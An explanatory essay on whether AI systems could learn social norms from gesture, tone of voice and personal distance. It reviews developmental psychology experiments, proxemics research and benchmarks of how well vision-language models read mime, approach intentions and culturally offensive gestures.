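# Learning human values from gesture, tone of voice and spatial behaviour: can embodied interaction ground norms for AI?

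## What the proposal claims

Value learning is AI research that tries to have systems learn human norms and values from data about people, since nobody has managed to write them all out as instructions. Most of that data is text. Some researchers in machine ethics, robotics and cognitive science think text is the wrong place to start, or at least an incomplete one. They want systems to learn norms partly as children do, by perceiving people, acting among them and registering how they react. They usually mean an embodied system, one that perceives and acts from a position in a physical or simulated space, such as a robot or a character in a virtual world.

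Suppose a delivery robot in an office corridor drives between two people who are talking. One of them steps back and frowns. The other says "fine" sharply. A transcript would contain only "fine", a word of consent. An onlooker could tell that the robot did something wrong only from the step back, the frown, the sharp tone and where everyone was standing.

A norm is a group's shared expectation about how people should behave in a kind of situation. For example, people in this office expect others to go round a conversation when there is room. A value is something people consider worth pursuing or protecting, and it can support a norm or count against it. Courtesy supports going round the conversation, but the value of a life counts against the detour if the robot is carrying a defibrillator to someone who has collapsed. The step, the frown and the tone are nonverbal cues. This term covers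 any gesture, facial expression, tone of voice, gaze, posture or distance from which others can learn something, even if the person didn't mean to teach them anything.

"Grounding" is more confusing because writers use it in two senses. The grounding of meaning is whatever connects a word or an internal representation to what it is about, while the grounding of a norm is whatever makes the norm hold or makes it right to follow. A robot could link the word "rude" to the right frowns and still follow an office rule that deserves no respect, such as going round managers but driving between cleaners. So it helps to ask separately whether a system recognises a norm, whether it has acquired the norm and will act on it next time, and whether anyone is justified in following it.

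### How language models get norms now

Language models already follow many norms of conversation, and they acquired nearly all of them through words. Developers first train a model to predict the next word in trillions of words from the internet, books and conversations, according to the World Economic Forum's article *When AI gets a body* (October 2025). People praise, scold and apologise throughout this text, and a model that predicts it well picks up regularities of conduct along with the grammar. In *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI*, Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues (2026) criticise the method but grant that it captures even subtle aspects of social reality. After this training, people rate or compare the model's answers, and the developers adjust the model towards the answers people prefer.

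Developers also write down principles for their models. In January 2026 the AI company Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), a long document about how its model Claude should behave. Fortune (2026) reported that Claude uses these principles during training to critique and revise its own responses, so that Anthropic does not rely on human feedback alone. Askell and colleagues generally prefer cultivated judgement to strict rules because they think rules often fail to anticipate a situation, but they keep a few absolute prohibitions. The previous version was a list of standalone principles, but Anthropic came to think that a model also needs the reasons behind them. OpenAI's counterpart, the Model Spec, uses a chain of command. OpenAI wants its models to follow the document and applicable instructions from the company, developers and users, and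 does not want them to pursue the benefit of humanity as a goal of their own.

Advocates of embodied learning, like Anthropic, object that rules fail in some situations. The rule "never pass between two people" fails in a fire, and also when the two people are leaning on opposite walls of a corridor and looking at their phones. Anthropic adds a written explanation of why a rule exists so that the model can work out the exceptions. Advocates of embodied learning would instead have the model learn from the reactions of the people in the corridor whether this was an exception.

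A model can learn from text alone that a frown often signals disapproval, because novels describe frowns and people stepping back. Current methods leave out particular reactions to the robot's own behaviour, such as someone the robot will meet again the next day frowning half a second after a manoeuvre. A rater who scored a written answer months earlier in another city cannot supply such a reaction. Adding a camera does not close the gap either. Vision-language-action models combine images, language and movement to steer a robot, and Pezzulo and colleagues point out that several of them are built on a pretrained language model. If the robot engages with its surroundings or with people at all, it does so after this pretraining and typically for a much shorter time.

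### Three claims that are easy to run together

A sentence like "AI can't share our values because it has no body" may rest on any of three claims, and different evidence bears on each.

The information claim is that nonverbal cues carry information about norms that text lacks. To test this, one could show some judges a transcript of the corridor episode and others the video with sound, ask them all whether the robot broke a norm, and check their answers against what the two people in the corridor say afterwards. If the video helps, that supports the claim only in part, so the experiment also needs judges who read a careful written description of the step and the tone. If they do as well as the judges who saw the video, then text can carry the information once someone has written it down, and what remains of the claim is the still useful observation that people seldom write it down.

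The meaning claim is that words for norms have no real meaning for a system without perception and action. It applies the symbol grounding problem to norms. High test scores cannot settle it, because a defender can accept every score and still deny that the model means anything by its answers. An argument about what meaning consists in does bear on it, as perhaps does evidence on whether systems that learn by acting form different internal representations from systems that learn from recorded data. Pezzulo and colleagues leave open the possibility that both kinds of system form similar representations of some domains, such as space. If researchers found the same for social concepts, that would remove one reason to believe the meaning claim, but the philosophical argument would remain.

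The most demanding claim is that a system must take part in social life to hold values at all. Holding a value takes more than predicting people's reactions, since a model could predict without error which manoeuvres people in the office resent and yet not treat their comfort as worth protecting. A defence of the claim has to specify what holding a value requires, perhaps having something at stake or being open to blame, and then show that only participants can meet that requirement. Studies of human development are of limited help here. Janhonen (2023), in *Socialisation approach to AI value acquisition*, cites a neurological study of socially deprived adolescents, which found abnormal brain responses connected with attributing intentions to antisocial behaviour. That is evidence about what human brains need in order to develop normally, but it does not show what a differently built system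 would need.

Someone can accept the information claim without accepting the other two, and an engineer who only wants the robot to stop annoying people needs only that claim. The meaning and participation claims are also separate. A robot that only ever handled cups in an empty kitchen could perceive and act, which might be enough to give "fragile" a meaning, but if the participation claim is true, the robot would still hold no values.

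### Channels, bodies and other people

The word "embodied" also combines three properties that a system can have separately: taking in several channels (kinds of signal, such as text, image, sound or touch), having a body, and having people respond to what it does. A model that processes recordings of the corridor takes in image and sound, but it has no position there and nobody reacts to it.

| System | Several channels | A body | People respond to it |
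|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot that handles only text | No | No | Yes, in typed words |
| Model that watches recordings | Yes | No | No |
| Robot alone in a warehouse | Yes | Yes | No |
| Robot in the corridor | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Recordings may be enough for the information claim, since film also captures a frown. But they have two shortcomings. People may expect different things of a robot than of a colleague, and footage of colleagues will not show the difference. The robot in the corridor can also run a small experiment: it can go round next time and check whether the frown disappears, whereas a model that learns from recordings is limited to the comparisons the footage happens to contain. Pezzulo, Parr and Friston (2025), in *Shared worlds, shared minds*, make the general point that agents which select their own inputs and generate new experiences can infer causal structure beyond the statistical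 patterns in a curated dataset.

Their commentary sets out three routes for robotics, which match the table fairly well. Developers could keep training systems passively on data that humans made and selected, have systems learn by acting on their physical surroundings, or extend that kind of learning to rich social settings. They accept that agency in learning may prove unnecessary if the datasets for passive training are large and diverse enough, and that for many applications it may not matter how a robot learned as long as it works. Learning by acting also takes a lot of time, energy and computing, and today's algorithms tend to perform poorly in noisy, ambiguous surroundings.

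Of the three properties, having a body is the most loosely defined. Janhonen counts a vocal interface or an on-screen character as an embodiment, because he requires only some tangible feature that makes the system part of the observable world. Pezzulo, Parr and Friston describe a digital sports coach that learns interactively without a body, by modelling performance figures to find out which advice helps athletes. For learning norms, then, people's responses seem to matter most, and a body is one way of getting them. The corridor example is a partial exception, because people don't step back from a chatbot, and a norm about passing between people applies only to something that takes up space.

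### What the proponents offer as evidence

Janhonen's article in *AI and Ethics* gives the fullest account of how the learning would work. People react to something the system has done. The system classifies the reaction as approval or disapproval from tone, face or posture, and links that judgement to the action and the situation. When it next has to choose, it takes into account the disapproval it predicts, and over many episodes it learns to avoid actions that would draw disapproval. Developers would then not have to specify a finite list of universal values. Janhonen would still build in some hard limits, such as a ban on killing, because a powerful robot should not learn about violence by trial and error. The proposal is based on social intuitionism, a theory in moral psychology that says moral judgements come mainly from intuition and emotion, and that people construct their reasons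 afterwards.

Most of Janhonen's evidence comes from human development. Very young infants, for instance, can tell approving from prohibiting tones in speech addressed to them; they smile at the approving ones and respond more negatively to the others. This supports the information claim for human learners. He has much less evidence about machines. He describes an experiment by Anja Austermann and Seiji Yamada in which people used speech, touch and prosody (the pitch, timing, loudness and stress of speech) to teach a robot whether it had performed as they wanted. Approval of how a robot does a task is quite different from a norm, and he concedes that such a system may need calibrating to each person because people give feedback so differently. He hypothesises that a system could internalise norms this way, but presents none that has. He comes close to the participation claim when he suggests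 that values may be internalised only through embodied learning and active social involvement, though he doubts that the learner would have to feel moral emotions.

The article from the World Economic Forum (its author's views, not the Forum's) describes robots much like the one in the corridor. They would learn from smiles, frowns, surprised looks, raised voices and people stepping away. People would also teach them deliberately, by demonstrating, by giving subtle negative feedback on mistakes, or by picking the most appropriate of several actions that the robot generates. A hospital robot could gradually learn bedside etiquette this way, but the article reports no robot that has done so and argues by analogy instead. Young chimpanzees take years to learn to crack nuts because they have to learn by watching adults who do not teach them, while human children get deliberate instruction. This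 analogy supports teaching robots deliberately, but gives little support to learning from frowns, since a person who frowns at a robot may not be trying to teach it. The article also makes an error in comparing data volumes. It puts GPT-4's training data at roughly a petabyte and calls the ten terabytes that a child has seen by age four close to that, although a petabyte is about a hundred times as much.

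*The SocialAI school* (2024) similarly draws on developmental psychology to study how an artificial agent might enter an existing culture, whereas other researchers have mostly studied how a culture emerges among artificial agents.

Pezzulo and colleagues (2026) start from the brain and focus on world models, which consist of hidden states of the environment and a model of how those states change, including in response to action. To hand over a fragile cup properly, a robot has to anticipate how the cup will behave in its grip and what breaking it would mean to the people involved. They argue that in humans such models develop through interaction and language is attached to them later, while current AI starts from language and attaches everything else to it. "Grounded" in their title therefore refers to the grounding of meaning, not to which norms are right.

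They support this with five examples of neural circuits, which serve to navigate, perceive objects as possibilities for action, explore, regulate the body and emotion, and distinguish self-caused from externally caused events. The last of these would be useful in the corridor, where the frown is feedback to the robot only if the robot caused it. The example closest to social life is a brain-imaging experiment in which people learned how competent and how popular some fictional characters were, then drew inferences about them. Activity in the entorhinal cortex, a region involved in navigation, was compatible with the grid-like code that the brain uses for physical space. So people may compare one another using circuits that evolved for navigation. But a system without such circuits might still be able to make the comparison, and competence and popularity are not norms.

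On norms, Pezzulo and colleagues only raise the possibility that systems trained through continuous interaction with people could develop representations more naturally aligned with human values. They also concede that nobody yet knows with confidence which features of biological learning are fundamental and which are accidents of evolution that an engineer could leave out.

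## How people convey norms through gesture, tone and distance

In the corridor, the frown, the sharp "fine" and the step back all suggested that the robot had done something wrong, but such cues work in different ways. Some show a feeling, and the person who stepped back may just have been frightened. Others direct attention. A colleague who glances at the free strip of floor along the wall shows the robot where to drive without judging what it did. Still others, such as a sharp tone aimed at the robot, are mild sanctions. Sanctions are responses that reward people for keeping to a norm or punish them for breaking it.

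Only a sanction is directly about a norm. The robot can learn from the fright alone that it frightened someone, but it would need more evidence to conclude that people in this office expect robots not to do that. The same movement can also serve any of these functions. People frown when they are angry, but also when they are concentrating or have the sun in their eyes.

In *Dances with Robots* (2026), the computer scientist Kate Hone lists reasons why people send emotional signals, drawing on the psychologist Michael Argyle. The body may react, as when someone looks disgusted at the smell of spoiled food. People may also spontaneously show an emotion through an expression that probably evolved as a signal, such as a fearful look that warns others. Or they may put on an expression deliberately, whether or not they feel the emotion, as when they smile at a present they didn't want. Deliberate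 expressions are the most common kind, and they depend on other people being present. Hone cites an observational study by Kraut and Johnston, who found that people were five to ten times more likely to smile at other people than at inanimate things.

People's control over their expressions both helps and hinders anyone trying to learn norms from them. A person who frowns on purpose probably wants somebody to notice, so the frown is more likely to be a comment on someone's conduct. But politeness is also a norm, and it often requires people to hide their disapproval. Someone may smile at a robot as it squeezes past and complain about it later.

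### Gesture, gaze and voice

Pointing and gaze mostly show what a person means. In *One-Year-Olds Comprehend the Communicative Intentions Behind Gestures in a Hiding Game* (Behne, Carpenter and Tomasello, 2005), an adult hid a toy in one of two containers, then pointed at the right one or looked back and forth between it and the child. Children as young as 14 months used these hints to find the toy. They did not treat similar movements as hints when the adult made them absent-mindedly, with a finger extended or a distracted gaze, so it mattered whether the adult addressed the gesture to the child. This seems important for the robot, which has to work out whether a glance is meant for it.

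Learners need cues such as pointing and gaze to work out what a sanction is about, though pointing at an object does not in itself teach a norm. If a parent says "no!" while a toddler is holding a spoon, standing on a chair and reaching for a socket, the direction of the parent's gaze shows which of these has to stop.

Tone of voice conveys approval and disapproval more directly. The infants in the previous section who could tell approving from prohibiting tones were responding partly to the melody of speech, as Anne Fernald (1993) showed in *Approval and Disapproval* by using languages they did not know. She played recordings of approvals and prohibitions to 120 five-month-olds from English-speaking homes. The infants reacted more positively to approvals and more negatively to prohibitions in English, German and Italian, as long as the speakers were talking to infants.

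However, Fernald did not find the effect with Japanese speech to infants or English speech to adults. The result therefore applies to an exaggerated way of talking that some adults use with babies, which is much less subtle than the sharp "fine" in the corridor. Tone also doesn't identify what the speaker disapproves of. A parent who wants to keep a baby away from a sharp object may speak in a clipped way and make a fearful or forbidding face, but the baby still has to connect the voice and the face with the object.

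Some cues only keep a conversation running. Speakers use them to hand over the turn, and according to Hone this happens so quickly that the signals work below conscious awareness. These cues matter for norms indirectly, because someone who misses them will interrupt people, which is rude in many settings. The people interrupted may not be able to explain what the person missed.

### Distance

The anthropologist Edward Hall, in *The Hidden Dimension* (1966), used the word proxemics for the study of how people use space. He distinguished four zones around a person in conversation:

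| Zone | Distance | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| Intimate | 0 to 18 inches (0 to 46 cm) | Touching, whispering |
| Personal | 18 inches to 4 feet (46 to 122 cm) | Talk among friends and acquaintances |
| Social | 4 to 12 feet (1.2 to 3.7 m) | Impersonal and formal business |
| Public | Over 12 feet (3.7 m) | Speaking to an audience |

The boundaries roughly follow what people can perceive. In the intimate zone, they feel each other's heat, smell each other, and see each other's faces blur. At social distance, they can only see and hear each other. At public distance, they raise their voices and make little eye contact. Someone who comes closer therefore forces more sensation on the other person, who may feel intruded upon and react badly.

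*Preferred Interpersonal Distances* (Sorokowska, Sorokowski and colleagues, 2017) starts the public zone at 210 cm, about 7 feet, rather than 12 feet, probably because Hall also divided each zone into a close and a far phase. A summary by the consultancy RapidBI puts the far phase of social distance at 7 to 12 feet and assigns it to formal business such as interviews. What a distance means also depends on the situation. According to the same summary, spouses use the close phase of personal distance, 18 to 30 inches, but so do people talking at a crowded party. If an engineer programmed the robot to treat any two people at that distance as a couple, it would misclassify guests at an office party.

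Hall thought culture was the main influence on these distances. He grouped Southern Europe, Latin America and the Arab countries as "contact cultures", where people stand closer and touch more, and contrasted them with North America, Northern Europe and Asia. Much of the support was anecdotal, and many early comparisons used foreign students in the United States, who may not behave as people do in their home countries.

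Sorokowska and colleagues collected much better data. In 2013 they surveyed 8,943 people at 53 sites in 42 countries, and tried to recruit ordinary members of the community rather than students. Participants imagined being one of two figures drawn at either end of a scale from 0 to 220 cm, and marked how close the other could come while they still felt comfortable talking. On average they wanted 135.1 cm between themselves and a stranger, 91.7 cm for an acquaintance and 31.9 cm for someone close to them. These averages fall within Hall's social, personal and intimate zones respectively.

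The differences between countries do not fit a simple division into contact and noncontact cultures. Romanians wanted the most distance from strangers, yet MinnPost's *How we define 'personal space' varies from person to person* (2017) pointed out that they were among those who stood closest to people they knew well. I would be wrong to make too much of Romania, however, 

because only 56 Romanians took part and 48 of them were women, who on average wanted more distance from strangers than men did. Temperature predicted distance better than wealth, collectivism or disease did. With each extra degree of average temperature, people wanted about 0.8 cm less distance from strangers but about 1.3 cm more from those close to them. The researchers offer some explanations for the reversal, such as people huddling together in the cold, but they describe the study as exploratory.

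A preferred distance is different from a norm. Someone may be most comfortable at 135 cm and still see nothing wrong with a stranger who stands at 100 cm, and in a full lift nobody expects 135 cm. The survey also recorded what people marked on paper, which may differ from where they actually stand. It did not specify the sex of the approaching person, which may partly explain why its result for women contradicts most earlier studies. Its figures would give the robot a sensible starting distance, but they don't show how close it could stand before people in a given office considered it rude.

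### How children pick up norms

Before babies can follow instructions, they look to other people's faces for guidance. In 1985 James Sorce and colleagues put 12-month-olds on a "visual cliff", a table with an apparent drop of 30 cm under safety glass. They chose this height because babies in a pilot study had stopped at the edge and looked at their mothers, apparently unsure. The mothers stood at the far side and silently held one expression. When the mother looked joyful, 74% of the babies crossed, compared with 73% when she looked interested, 11% when she looked angry and none when she looked afraid.

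However, babies used their caregiver's expression only when they couldn't tell by looking whether it was safe to cross. I-LABS's *Visual Cliff Experiment* describes a version in which researchers reduced the drop to a few centimetres. Nearly three quarters of the babies didn't look at their caregiver, and those who did crossed even if the caregiver seemed afraid.

A fearful face at a cliff warns of danger, so a baby who heeds it is not necessarily learning a norm. An angry face is more like a prohibition, and it also stopped nearly all the babies. Since the babies did much the same in both cases, the experiment can't show whether they took the angry face to mean "that's dangerous" or "you mustn't". The robot faces the same ambiguity when someone gasps, because it may be about to hit a coffee cup or it may have broken a rule.

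Children give better evidence of norms when they object to somebody else breaking one, because their own safety and comfort aren't involved. Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello (2008), in *The Sources of Normativity*, taught children made-up games and then had a puppet called Max join in. In "daxing", players used a wooden bat to push a block across a board and into a gutter. The experimenter also tilted the board so that the block slid in, and treated this as a mistake. Max later announced he was going to dax, and tilted the board.

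Each child also took part in control tasks, in which the experimenter presented both actions as equally good and Max only announced that he would show the child something. He made the same movements in both conditions, so a child who just disliked tilting should have objected equally often in each. The researchers tested 24 two-year-olds and 24 three-year-olds, and counted protests in normative language ("It does not go like this!") separately from commands ("Take the stick!"). Three-year-olds made significantly more normative protests when Max was breaking a rule than in the control tasks. Two-year-olds did not, but when the researchers also counted commands, they found more protest against mistakes across the two age groups.

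In a follow-up with 24 three-year-olds, every child learned the game in both conditions, and Max always built with the blocks. The children protested much more if he had announced that he was going to dax than if he had said he would rather build. They apparently understood that a game's rules apply only to those who are playing it. A robot would similarly need to recognise that the norm about conversations doesn't apply during a fire.

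Researchers dispute how much this tells us about social norms. *Young children's protest* (Brandl, Esken and colleagues, 2015) questions what protest against a broken game rule can reveal about a child's understanding of norms. *Developing an understanding of social norms and games* argues that the rules that define a game are not social norms at all. This argument has some merit, because the rule about the bat defines daxing. Someone who tilts the board isn't really daxing, whereas someone who barges through a conversation in a corridor is still walking down the corridor, but rudely. The same paper holds that children begin to learn norms in their first year, as a practical skill acquired through emotional engagement and nonverbal agreement with others. That account suits advocates of embodied learning better than the puppet studies do, since Rakoczy and colleagues relied on an adult who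 named the game and marked or explained its rules.

### Norms that nobody taught

In *Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm*, Schmidt, Butler and colleagues (2016) tested whether children infer a norm without being taught it. They ran two experiments with 48 three-year-olds each, divided evenly among three conditions. In the first, an adult took objects out of her bag and did something arbitrary with them once, such as using a hooked branch to pull another object towards her. In the pedagogical condition, she made eye contact and said "Look!" In the intentional condition, a stranger at another table did the same thing deliberately without addressing the child. In the accidental condition, the stranger did it by mistake and said "Oops!" Max, who had been asleep, then achieved much the same result in a different way.

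Each child had four opportunities to protest. The table gives the average number on which they did.

| Adult's action | Objects from the adult's bag | Junk from a rubbish bag |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate, addressed to the child | 1.56 | 0.94 |
| Deliberate, not addressed to the child | 1.13 | 0.81 |
| Accidental | 0.38 | 0.19 |

The second experiment (right-hand column) was meant to rule out the possibility that the objects had a proper use. The adult pulled items such as bits of bark and crumpled paper from a rubbish bag, looked puzzled by them and laughed before acting. Children still protested significantly more after deliberate actions than after accidental ones, although nobody had expressed approval or disapproval of anything. Schmidt and colleagues conclude that the norm could only have come from the children, whom they call "promiscuous normativists".

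If that's right, the learner contributes much of the norm, which is a problem for the proposal to learn from reactions. Children may need few frowns because they already assume that there is a right way to do things. A robot that registers the same frowns would not assume this unless its designers or its training supplied the assumption. The assumption can also mislead, as it did when the children inferred a norm about pulling bark with a branch where none existed. A robot that was equally quick to infer norms might see one person walk on the left and reprimand everyone else for not doing so.

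The result deserves some caution. Most children did not protest on most occasions, although Schmidt and colleagues note that shyness may have held some back and that studies with explicit teaching have found similar rates. They also counted commands, demonstrations and telling tales to the adult as protest. A child could have produced some of these responses without believing in any norm, simply because they found the adult's deliberate action more interesting and wanted Max to copy it. Schmidt and colleagues limit their claim to arbitrary actions that seem to be done for their own sake, since children clearly don't see a norm in everything people do on purpose.

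Eye contact made no significant difference in either experiment, but gaze may still contribute. With 16 children in each condition, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect, and earlier work by Butler, Schmidt, Tomasello and colleagues (2015) reported that children use teaching cues to adjust how strongly they infer a norm.

### What infants bring with them

Children begin enforcing rules early. In *Eighteen‐Month‐Old Infants Correct Non‐Conforming Actions by Others*, Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello (2019) taught toddlers a simple game-like action and reported that the toddlers corrected people who did it differently. Children that age have already had a year and a half of social life, so researchers have to test much younger infants to find out what children bring to learning norms.

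In *Social Evaluation by Preverbal Infants*, Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom (2007) showed babies a wooden character with eyes that tried and failed to climb a hill. A second character pushed it up, and a third pushed it down. When the babies could reach for either the helper or the hinderer, they seemed to prefer the helper, which 14 of the 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds chose. Many people took this to mean that humans start evaluating others' conduct before anyone could have taught them to.

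Later attempts to replicate the finding had mixed results, so a large group of laboratories, with Hamlin among the participants, preregistered a common procedure. In *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, Lucca and colleagues (2025) reported the results for 567 infants aged 5.5 to 10.5 months from 37 laboratories. In the version with a climber, 49.34% chose the helper, consistent with random choice. In a control version, where the characters pushed an inanimate object, 55.85% chose the character that pushed it up, which also did not differ reliably from chance.

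This is much stronger evidence than the original study of 28 infants. The hill experiment can no longer serve as proof that humans are born with a moral sense that machines lack. Babies might still have a preference for helpers that is weak, develops later or shows up in other tasks. The three-year-olds' readiness to infer norms is a separate finding, and it could come from three years of being corrected.

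### Where the signals mislead

Even a learner with the right expectations has to read the cues, and facial expressions are less reliable than they seem. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reviewed the research on whether people make particular faces when they feel particular emotions. People scowl when angry and smile when happy more often than chance, but they often express anger in other ways, and they also scowl when they are not angry. How people express an emotion varies with the culture and the situation, and even the same person expresses it differently on different occasions. The review therefore concludes that anger can't be inferred from a scowl alone.

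Cowen, Sauter and colleagues (2019) replied in *Mapping the Passions* that this research had concentrated on about six emotions and one standard face for each. They argued that people express many more emotions, and that face, voice and body together carry much more information than those six faces. In 2021, Cowen and other colleagues used machine learning to analyse six million videos from 144 countries, and found that 16 facial expressions tended to occur in similar contexts around the world. Barrett objected that the software had learned from human raters' labels. It could therefore detect what raters would call an expression of joy at a wedding, but nobody had checked what the person in the video felt.

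Neither side would have the robot in the corridor rely on a single frown, and both accept that context matters. The robot doesn't need to distinguish anger from contempt as long as it can detect that somebody objects. Still, Janhonen's proposal starts with a system that classifies reactions as approval or disapproval, and errors at that step would carry over into every norm it learns. Hone calls accurate recognition of emotions across cultures and outside the laboratory an open research aim.

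Gestures with a fixed meaning are clearer to people who know them, but others are more likely to misread them. For *Gestures* (1979), Desmond Morris and colleagues asked people at 40 locations, mostly in Europe, what 20 gestures meant. Many understood a ring formed by thumb and forefinger as "good", but in France it often meant "zero", and in some other places, including parts of Turkey, it was obscene. To judge whether a gesture in a photograph is offensive, a model would need to know where the people in it come from.

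Hall observed that speakers leave part of a message unsaid and rely on listeners to fill it in, and that cultures differ in what they leave out. Americans of his day did not tell a shoeshine boy which colour of polish to use, because it seemed obvious, so in Japan they might get their brown shoes back black.

Expectations about distance can change quickly even within one place. Researchers compared nearly 14,000 responses from before and during the COVID-19 pandemic and found that preferred distances had grown by 54% worldwide, in every country and for every type of relationship. Oddly, people also reported touching each other more. A robot that had learned people's preferred distances in 2019 would have stood too close to them in 2021.

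## How well current models read gesture and personal distance

Before the robot in the corridor can learn from someone stepping back, it has to detect the step and distinguish it from other movements, such as a shift in weight. Many researchers now try to do this with vision-language models, which take in images or video and answer questions about them in text. These models are good at naming everyday activities in ordinary footage, but such footage contains many clues besides movement. If a video shows a gym, a barbell and someone in sports clothes, a model can answer "weightlifting" without interpreting much of the person's movement.

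### Mimed actions

Cho, Lin and colleagues (2025) removed this help in *Can Vision Language Models Understand Mimed Actions?* They used motion capture to record two actors miming actions such as shooting a basketball or playing the violin, then transferred the movements to an animated character against a blank background. They kept a recording only if at least two of three authors gave it the same label without having seen the name of the action. The remaining 86 recordings, covering 47 kinds of action, make up a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) called MIME. Because the character is animated, the researchers could change the background, the camera angle or its clothes without changing the movement.

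The study tested six models and recruited 60 people for comparison. The multiple-choice version had four possible answers, so guessing would give 25%. In the other version, people and models had to name the action in their own words. The best model was Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash.

| Background | Gemini, multiple choice | Gemini, own words | People, multiple choice | People, own words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
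| Blank | 52.3% | 19.8% | 99.6% | 89.5% |
| Matching (a basketball court for a basketball shot) | 68.6% | 51.2% | 98.5% | 89.2% |
| Misleading (a living room for a basketball shot) | 37.2% | 12.8% | 99.2% | 93.4% |

The character moves the same way in all three rows, so the differences in Gemini's scores come from the scenery. For instance, Gemini mistook climbing for conducting an orchestra when the background was a concert hall. When Cho and colleagues showed the models real footage of the same actions, with the usual equipment and surroundings, all the models got nearly perfect scores on multiple choice. A model can therefore score high on ordinary video even if it is poor at recognising movement.

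Inferring behaviour from the setting is reasonable up to a point, since people on basketball courts do shoot basketballs. But people who break a norm are often doing something that doesn't fit the setting, so a model that relies mostly on the setting would tend to miss those cases, which is a problem if it is supposed to learn norms.

The researchers had Gemini describe each movement before naming it, then sorted the failures by hand. The description was wrong in about 80% of them. For example, Gemini described someone doing arm curls as winding up and throwing a ball. In about 15%, the description was right but Gemini named the wrong movement, such as calling a baseball pitch bowling. A model's written description may not match what it extracted from the video. But if most of the errors do come from misreading the video, giving the model more text about what gestures mean would not fix them.

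Some of the gap may be due to the test. Three worked examples raised the multiple-choice score of OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini from 41.9% to 74.4%, which suggests that its low score was partly due to unfamiliarity with the task. With the same examples, though, its score for naming actions in its own words fell slightly. Models trained mainly on real footage may also be at a disadvantage with animation, although people had no difficulty with it.

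On the other hand, mime is an easy kind of nonverbal communication. Cho and colleagues chose it because people agree about what it represents, whereas they often disagree about what a shrug or a glance means. The six models are also old now, and several were small even for their time, so we can't infer from the 52.3% what the best current models would score.

### Telling whether someone wants the robot

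*Social Intuition vs. Machine Reasoning* (Lorenzo-Louis, Luvison and Ivaldi, 2026) tests more recent models, in a situation closer to the corridor. A stationary robot holds out a tray, and the task is to predict whether a particular person nearby is about to take something from it or put something on it. The test uses 100 short clips from the robot's camera. In 25 of them the person used the tray, and the clip stopped about a second beforehand. In the other 75 the person didn't use it, and the clip stopped about a second before they came closest, so a model couldn't get these right just by detecting that the person was far away.

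The researchers scored the answers by F1, which combines precision (the share of "yes" answers that were right) with recall (the share of real cases that got a "yes"). A perfect score is 1, and answering "yes" every time would score 0.40 on these clips.

| Who answered | What they saw | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| People | Video | 0.77 |
| People | Moving skeleton over a still image of the scene | 0.57 |
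| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | One cropped picture of the person | 0.57 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Video and cropped picture | 0.53 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Video | 0.48 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Video | 0.47 |

People did much better with the full video, which let them see where someone was looking and whether that person's hands were full, but the best model did worse with the video than with a single picture. Size didn't help either, as Qwen3.8-Max, which has 2.4 trillion parameters, did worse than a model roughly one-seventieth its size.

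Judging by their written reasoning, models given video often reduced the question to whether the person was coming closer. Qwen3.8-Max caught 84% of the people who went on to use the tray, but two thirds of its "yes" answers were wrong. A robot that relied on it would often offer its tray to people who were only walking past. When the researchers allowed it up to eight times as much reasoning, its score rose only to 0.51.

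These results are preliminary. With only 25 positive clips, a handful of different answers would change a score noticeably, and the five people who judged the videos disagreed considerably. The researchers did not test the largest models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. They also didn't test pointing or mime, so newer models may have improved on MIME without improving on this task. But the study shows that at least some models from 2026 still have trouble with a judgement that people make in a few seconds.

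A robot might not need to get every cue right, however. In *Using Vision-Language Models as Proxies for Social Intelligence in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bu, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2025), a researcher secretly steered a rubbish bin on wheels around a university café for five days. To collect a wide range of reactions, the operator approached people whether or not they seemed interested, and sometimes came up from behind or interrupted a conversation. People threw rubbish into the bin in 42 of the 106 approaches, and the operator gave up in the other 64.

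The team then ran an automatic system on recordings from two of the days. Simple detectors picked out moments when a person's gaze shifted or the robot came within 1.2 metres. Gemini 2.5 Flash then described what the person was doing in each clip and chose whether the robot should approach, leave or keep probing for a clearer signal.

An expert who had steered such robots checked the output. For clips triggered by a gaze shift, Gemini's descriptions were right 60% of the time, but its choice of action was right 73% or 74% of the time, depending on how the team combined several answers. Bu and colleagues explain that the model could miss or invent a brief glance and still get the person's overall intention right. Counting probing as correct whenever the scene was ambiguous also raised the action score. The team didn't compare the system with a simple rule for choosing actions, so it is hard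 to say how good 74% is.

The action matters more than the description for a bin that only has to decide whether to come closer, but a robot trying to learn a norm depends more on its description of a person's reaction, because it has to connect that reaction with something it just did. If it invents a glance, or attributes a real one to the wrong cause, it may learn a norm that nobody holds.

People in the café repeated their signals and made them more obvious when the robot didn't respond, for instance by giving it a second dismissive look. A robot could therefore miss some cues and still learn from the stronger ones that follow, though by then it has already bothered somebody. Gaze shifts were most common at about 1.2 metres, where Hall put the boundary between personal and social distance. This is better evidence for the boundary than questionnaire answers, since these people were reacting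 to an actual robot.

### Gestures that offend in some countries

A model can identify a hand shape correctly and still be wrong about what the gesture means to the people present. In *Mind the Gesture*, Yerukola, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) tested this for gestures with a fixed meaning, such as the ring of thumb and forefinger from the previous section. They paired 25 gestures with countries, drawing 181 pairs in which the gesture was reportedly offensive from travel advice, etiquette guides and anthropological studies. They added 43 pairs for the United States and Canada, and another 64 that language models had suggested, mainly to find places where a gesture that offends Americans is harmless.

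This made 288 pairs covering 85 countries. The team recruited 268 people from 51 countries to judge them, with about five judgements per pair. The judges came from the same region as the country in question, but not always from the country itself.

The vision-language models received a picture of a gesture and the name of a country, and had to say how offensive the gesture was there. GPT-4o caught 87% of the offensive cases but called 58% of the harmless ones offensive. Some other models did no better than chance. Adding a description of a scene, such as a man making the gesture at a women's community gathering, led the models that already flagged too many gestures as offensive to flag even more.

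Language models given a description of the gesture instead of a picture had the same problem. The most extreme was Gemma-2b, a small model from Google, which labelled nearly every case offensive and so got 99% of the offensive cases right but only 1% of the harmless ones.

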